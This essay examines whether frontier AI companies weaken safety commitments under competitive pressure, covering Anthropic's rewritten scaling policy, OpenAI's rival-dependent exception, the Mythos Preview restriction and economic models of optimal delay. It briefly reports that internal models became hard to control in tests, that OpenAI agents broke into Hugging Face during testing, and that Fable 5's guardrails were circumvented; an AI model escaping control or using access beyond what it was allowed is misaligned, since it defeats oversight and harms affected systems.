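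But the old policy's main purpose was to stop Anthropic if it could not make its models safe, and the new one does not do that. GovAI's researchers point out that Anthropic could have made other binding promises with little downside, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or requiring board approval to release very capable models.

The rewrite also removed a constraint that would probably have applied within nine months. GovAI explains that the new threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of progress, which was Anthropic's earlier working definition of its highest research threshold. By November 2026, Anthropic had met a revised version of that threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to show much stronger safeguards, pause, or invoke an exemption.

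Karnofsky wrote in February that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. They openly defended the choice, arguing that a unilateral slowdown would not make the world safer. Gan's model of the race suggests that it would help, though much less than a common rule.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that it was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

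### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy has always made an exception for competitors' behaviour, but that exception has grown. GovAI found that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has started from a lower level of protection, which it promises to raise if its competitors are careful or it has a clear lead.

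OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a similar exception, under which OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

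Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, while a rival's stop 60. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stop only 61 and still be the more protective company. If attackers can easily switch to the rival's model, OpenAI could argue that its weaker filters make little difference. One careless developer could therefore lead to weaker protection at every company with a similar clause.

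If OpenAI uses the clause, outsiders should find out, because the company has to announce the adjustment. But its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

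### Whether companies kept their promises to governments

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed scoring guide and used it to score each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

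A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, which is different from finding a broken promise. Companies have some reason to keep their security measures secret, though they could let an auditor confirm them. The large differences between companies suggest that competition does not determine how well they behave, since OpenAI was under as much commercial pressure as anyone.

The companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, so eight of the twenty eventual signatories still had none. SaferAI's low scores show that many of the published frameworks contained little. But the leading developers had all published one, so the companies racing hardest did not simply neglect their promises.

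### Shorter tests and late reports

The clearest accusation of haste concerns testing. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days. They had six months to study GPT-4 before its release in 2023. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient.

OpenAI's framework from the same month gives a similar explanation. The company was releasing better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower studies to check them. Anthropic's decision to evaluate less often also had a plausible technical reason. But the companies need faster tests largely because of the release schedules they choose. Testers have sometimes had too little time, as when the UK AI Security Institute could not finish its monitoring tests on Astra.

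Late reports are harder to defend than short tests, because a company that has finished its tests can describe them with little effort. TechCrunch reported in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card. Google called the release experimental and published a card in April. That month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both cases suggest that the release date mattered more than informing the public, though neither shows that anyone knowingly accepted a catastrophic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires a report with each new frontier model, so similar delays could be illegal.

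### What employees say

Several safety researchers have left OpenAI and blamed its priorities. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) recounts that Jan Leike said safety culture had given way to product pressure, a claim OpenAI disputed. Leike had helped lead the team that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter criticising, among other things, agreements that kept staff from speaking out.

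These people saw decisions that outsiders could not, and some gave up senior jobs. But the most worried employees are the most likely to resign, and those who think their company is careful have little reason to publish a letter. Most of the complaints are also about company culture rather than a particular release that managers knew to be unsafe. Kokotajlo told Mills in September 2026 that people inside the companies have "conflicted feelings" about their work and keep discussing whether they should stop.

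The doubts had spread by November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described internal debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The debates also covered whether to keep future models for internal use only.

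Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Better information could help if executives underestimate the danger, but not if they understand it and choose profit anyway.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

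Mills's sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what share of the thousands of staff agree with them. Their account is strong evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but weaker evidence about its outcome, because much of it concerns what executives might do. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

### The restriction of Mythos Preview

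On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but gave access only to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. According to LLM Stats, a site that compares AI models, these were 12 partner organisations and about 40 others that Anthropic had vetted.

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Nolan (2026) reports that the restriction was meant to give defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers had similar tools. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction was necessary and noted that the flaws included some in every major operating system and web browser.

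Anthropic made this decision six weeks after it dropped its general promise to pause, which counts against the idea that the rewritten policy freed it to release whatever it liked. The new policy did not require the restriction, since it had no threshold for cyberattacks. According to LLM Stats, the decision came from concern about the model's offensive abilities and not from the policy. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can hold back a valuable product, but it does not show that written frameworks restrain companies. Restraint that rests on the leaders' judgement can disappear when the leaders or their views change.

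Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported early figures showing that at least 95% of sessions never needed the weaker model. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that a model supposedly too dangerous to release had become safe enough after two months and "some guardrails".

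The objection overlooks that Anthropic kept restricting the version with fewer safeguards. Only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can use the latest one, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though the company has extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. But Marcus was right to question the guardrails. Someone found a way around them soon after the launch, which appears to have prompted the government order that made Anthropic take both models down. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic's reply that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

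### Costly restraint or good business

The restriction cost Anthropic nine weeks of general sales of its best model while competitors kept selling theirs, and the company promised Glasswing participants and others $100 million in free use. It charged paying participants two and a half times what Fable 5 later cost, but there were few of them. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone, in which case it lost fewer sales than it seems.

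Holding the model back also brought publicity, because calling it too dangerous to sell suggested that it was very capable. Marcus points out that Anthropic's valuation rose afterwards, though the model's abilities could have raised it without the restriction. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but was less sure that it was much better at finding them in practice.

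Stratechery, a business newsletter, argues that Anthropic's safety decisions regularly suit its commercial interests. With Fable 5, the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days, which it said was necessary to detect jailbreaks. It also planned to secretly make the model less useful for building competing language models, but dropped the secrecy after criticism. Stratechery nevertheless says that Anthropic's leaders believe their own explanations and that the cautious release of Mythos was justified.

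Commercial interests may still have shaped their judgement despite that belief. People can sincerely favour a safety measure because they never have a pressing reason to oppose it. If a measure helps both safety and sales, even the people who chose it may not know which benefit persuaded them.

Decisions that cost a company money without an obvious commercial benefit are therefore better evidence. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost government work, though its refusal also won it admirers. OpenAI delayed Astra, which many customers would have paid for. Less visibly, a written policy led Anthropic to build stronger filters against biological and chemical weapons. Karnofsky says the company would not have made them so hard to jailbreak without something like the Responsible Scaling Policy. The work took effort from teams with other priorities, and the filters annoyed customers by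 blocking harmless requests.

Karnofsky also predicted in February that no frontier company would slow development significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI halted its largest reinforcement learning run in August, partly to satisfy its framework, but restarted it within weeks. Anthropic's pause of 30 November is a harder test, because the company now has public shareholders and the pause covers new advanced models in general. But it stops only their general release, not their development. The cost to Anthropic will depend on how long the pause lasts and whether competitors win over its customers in the meantime.

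## The premise that more caution would be worth its cost

A decision distorted by pressure can still be right. If the water company tests its valve less often to save money, but the remaining tests still catch nearly every fault, the town loses almost nothing. Similarly, AI companies could limit their attention to catastrophic risk for bad reasons and still give it about as much as it deserves. Whether they do depends on what more caution would achieve and what people would give up for it.

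More caution can mean spending more on safety while development continues at the same speed, or slowing development. Safety work uses money, researchers and computing power that could go elsewhere, while slowing down postpones the benefits people hope to get from AI, including new medicines and higher incomes. Because the sacrifices differ, a good argument for one may not justify the other.

### The value of removing a small risk

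US agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million when they set safety rules. This figure describes what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they pay $10 million and save one life on average. At that rate, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US economic output per head (about $85,000).

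In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to human extinction. The $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, so people could spread the payment over the years before the danger arrives. Over 10 to 20 years, the payment would be 5–10% of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though Jones doubts that 4% was the right amount.

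These figures assume that the money removes the whole risk. In his main model, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Other assumptions give different results:

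| Change to the main assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable part | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Only the last row gives weight to people not yet born. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think governments should rely on that analysis rather than on arguments about the far future, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

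Under the main assumptions, the first dollar of spending prevents roughly $3 of expected loss. If the risk were 0.1%, that dollar would prevent only about 30 cents of loss, and it would be best to spend nothing. It would also be best to spend nothing if spending were a fifth as effective. Jones ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2% and a wide range for the other inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

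Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. There may also be too few qualified researchers to use the proposed sums well. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the US should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on safety. Goldman Sachs, cited by Mills, expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years, so Jones's minimum would be over a fifth of the yearly average.

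But current spending could be too low even if Jones's estimate of $310 billion a year is ten times too high. At $310 billion a year, the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment would last less than a month, even if all of it went to AI safety.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when people should refuse AI altogether. He supposes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI also helps them live longer:

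| Value of an extra dollar after income doubles | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About half as much | 35% | 57% |
| A quarter as much | 4.9% | 29% |
| An eighth as much | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, well-being has a ceiling, however high income rises. Even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk in the middle row only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer life makes a much bigger difference because it offsets the risk of death directly.

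This is a choice between using AI now and never using it, so a risk below the limit doesn't justify hurrying. If the middle row applies and the risk is 4%, AI is worth having. But if a year of safety work would cut the risk to 2%, waiting would be better still, because the whole gain from faster growth is worth a 4.9% risk and a year's delay loses only a small part of that gain. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

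### The best time to launch

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case against long delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 with it if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching it immediately would give people a longer expected life than never launching it, unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%.

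Waiting can be better than either. In Bostrom's basic model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before the launch. If the risk from AI is 20%, another year of waiting is worthwhile when safety work would lower that risk by more than about two percentage points. His formula gives these delays:

| Risk of catastrophe if launched today | Best delay if the risk falls by 10% a year | Best delay if it halves every year |
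|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Most of these delays are short, but some end while the risk is still very high. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19% if safety work is slow, or to about 3% if it is fast.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the best delay in the 20% row would grow from 8 months to nearly 11 years when safety work is slow. Bostrom's model also overestimates deaths during a short delay, because it spreads deaths evenly over time when most people alive today will die decades from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, a third of the rate he uses.

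Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He acknowledges that very long delays can be best for someone who also values future generations, because even a small reduction in extinction risk then protects far more lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to leaving out future generations and argues that most people would reject such gambles anyway. Half the respondents in the Australian survey refused a similar gamble at a risk of only 1%. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. But Bostrom points out that old and seriously ill people have the most to gain from an early launch, and a majority vote could overrule them.

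Bostrom suggests developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, since researchers can learn most from the finished system. This works only if they can contain the system while they study it. The company also needs a large enough lead over its competitors to pause, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead.

### Learning about harm before or after AI spreads

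The value of waiting also depends on how people find out whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. In the paper's example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming, so after 20 such years the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%.

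The best policy in this example is to adopt the technology slowly at first, taking about 40 years to reach every sector. If the technology improves faster, the best policy takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a late start gives up little of a very prosperous future. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement instead favours faster adoption. Rules that reliably prevented misuse could also justify moving faster.

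In the model, people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that they learn by using it. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, which is especially helpful if people can still stop using the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to schools as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

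Gans's argument is convincing for harms that society can survive and correct, but much weaker for a disaster that society might not survive. Developers can also discover some dangers without releasing anything, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. These results therefore support releasing AI quickly for ordinary uses and more slowly giving it control of systems like power grids. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt the technology first.

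### How a delay can backfire

A delay can increase the risk if a less careful developer uses it to catch up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 10% chance. A year's delay would reduce the careful company's figure to 4%, but if there is a 30% chance that the rival launches first during that year, the overall risk rises to 5.8%. The delay lowers the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below one in six. A rule that bound both companies would remove this problem only if neither could evade it.

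Even an enforceable pause has risks. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Governments might exempt military projects, which get less public scrutiny. An early pause that seemed pointless could make people unwilling to accept a later one, and a pause with no clear end could become permanent. Most of these risks depend on how a government designs the pause.

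Safety rules can also protect large companies from competition. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 25% for a start-up with $200 million. The three American state laws partly avoid this by reserving their heaviest duties for large developers, but they therefore supervise small ones less. Having fewer competitors usually means higher prices and less choice, though in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn it also means that developers rush less.

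### More safety work at the same speed

Most of these objections are about delay and are weak arguments against extra safety spending. A company that hires more people to secure its model weights doesn't delay a cancer drug, and a government that pays for safety research doesn't help a foreign rival catch up. Someone who accepts Bostrom's case for an early launch could therefore also accept Jones's case for a large safety budget.

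Better-funded safety work could shorten the optimal delay. In the 50% row of Bostrom's results, faster safety progress cuts that delay from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 3%. In the 5% row, it makes a short delay worthwhile because more safety progress happens during the wait.

But money can't fully replace time. In Gan's model of the race, a company that uses four times as much computing power for safety learns only one and a half times as fast. That ratio is an assumption, but some safety work clearly takes time, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use. Slowing down without doing safety work can do harm, since people then spend longer exposed to risky models that nobody is making safer.

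The harm from a slowdown also depends on what slows down. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that companies should stop putting their vast computing power into improving models. Customers could still use existing models and would lose only the improvements. They would lose far more if all AI services stopped.

### The view that catastrophic risk gets too much attention

Some critics think companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators suggest that the two companies want public favour and influence over the rules, at a time when both were preparing to go public. Companies that warn their product is dangerously powerful also advertise its power. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks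 blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Neither reply rules out a commercial motive, but a company can also profit from a true warning. Companies have reason to exaggerate what their future models could do and to play down the dangers of the ones they already sell, so both kinds of statement need outside evidence. Some comes from people with less to gain, such as testers at the UK AI Security Institute. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, quit his job in September 2026 and called for a pause. Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them, since California argues in its lawsuit that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous.

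Other sceptics expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and computers did. Jones cites research by the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who found that growth could even slow at first while organisations adapt. Slow adoption would give society more time to prepare for problems such as unemployment, but a catastrophe doesn't require widespread adoption. One group could misuse a model that most businesses have never tried, and AI developers already use their own models heavily. Society would also lose less from a delay at the frontier if adoption were slow, because most of the economy would still be learning to use existing models.

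A third group wants to put present harms first. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from safety problems that already exist. She said that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people, and that companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance or the environmental effects of data centres. These harms are certain and have identifiable victims, while estimates of extinction risk vary widely. Legislators also have limited time, so a hearing about superintelligence may take the place of one about military AI.

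It doesn't follow that catastrophic risk gets too much attention in absolute terms, since governments could be neglecting it and present harms alike. Incident reports, independent testing and better control of AI agents would reduce both the present-day hacking that Shoker worries about and the chance of a larger disaster later. But research on controlling superintelligence does little for people whom an AI-guided weapon might kill this year, so it competes with work on present harms for money and staff.
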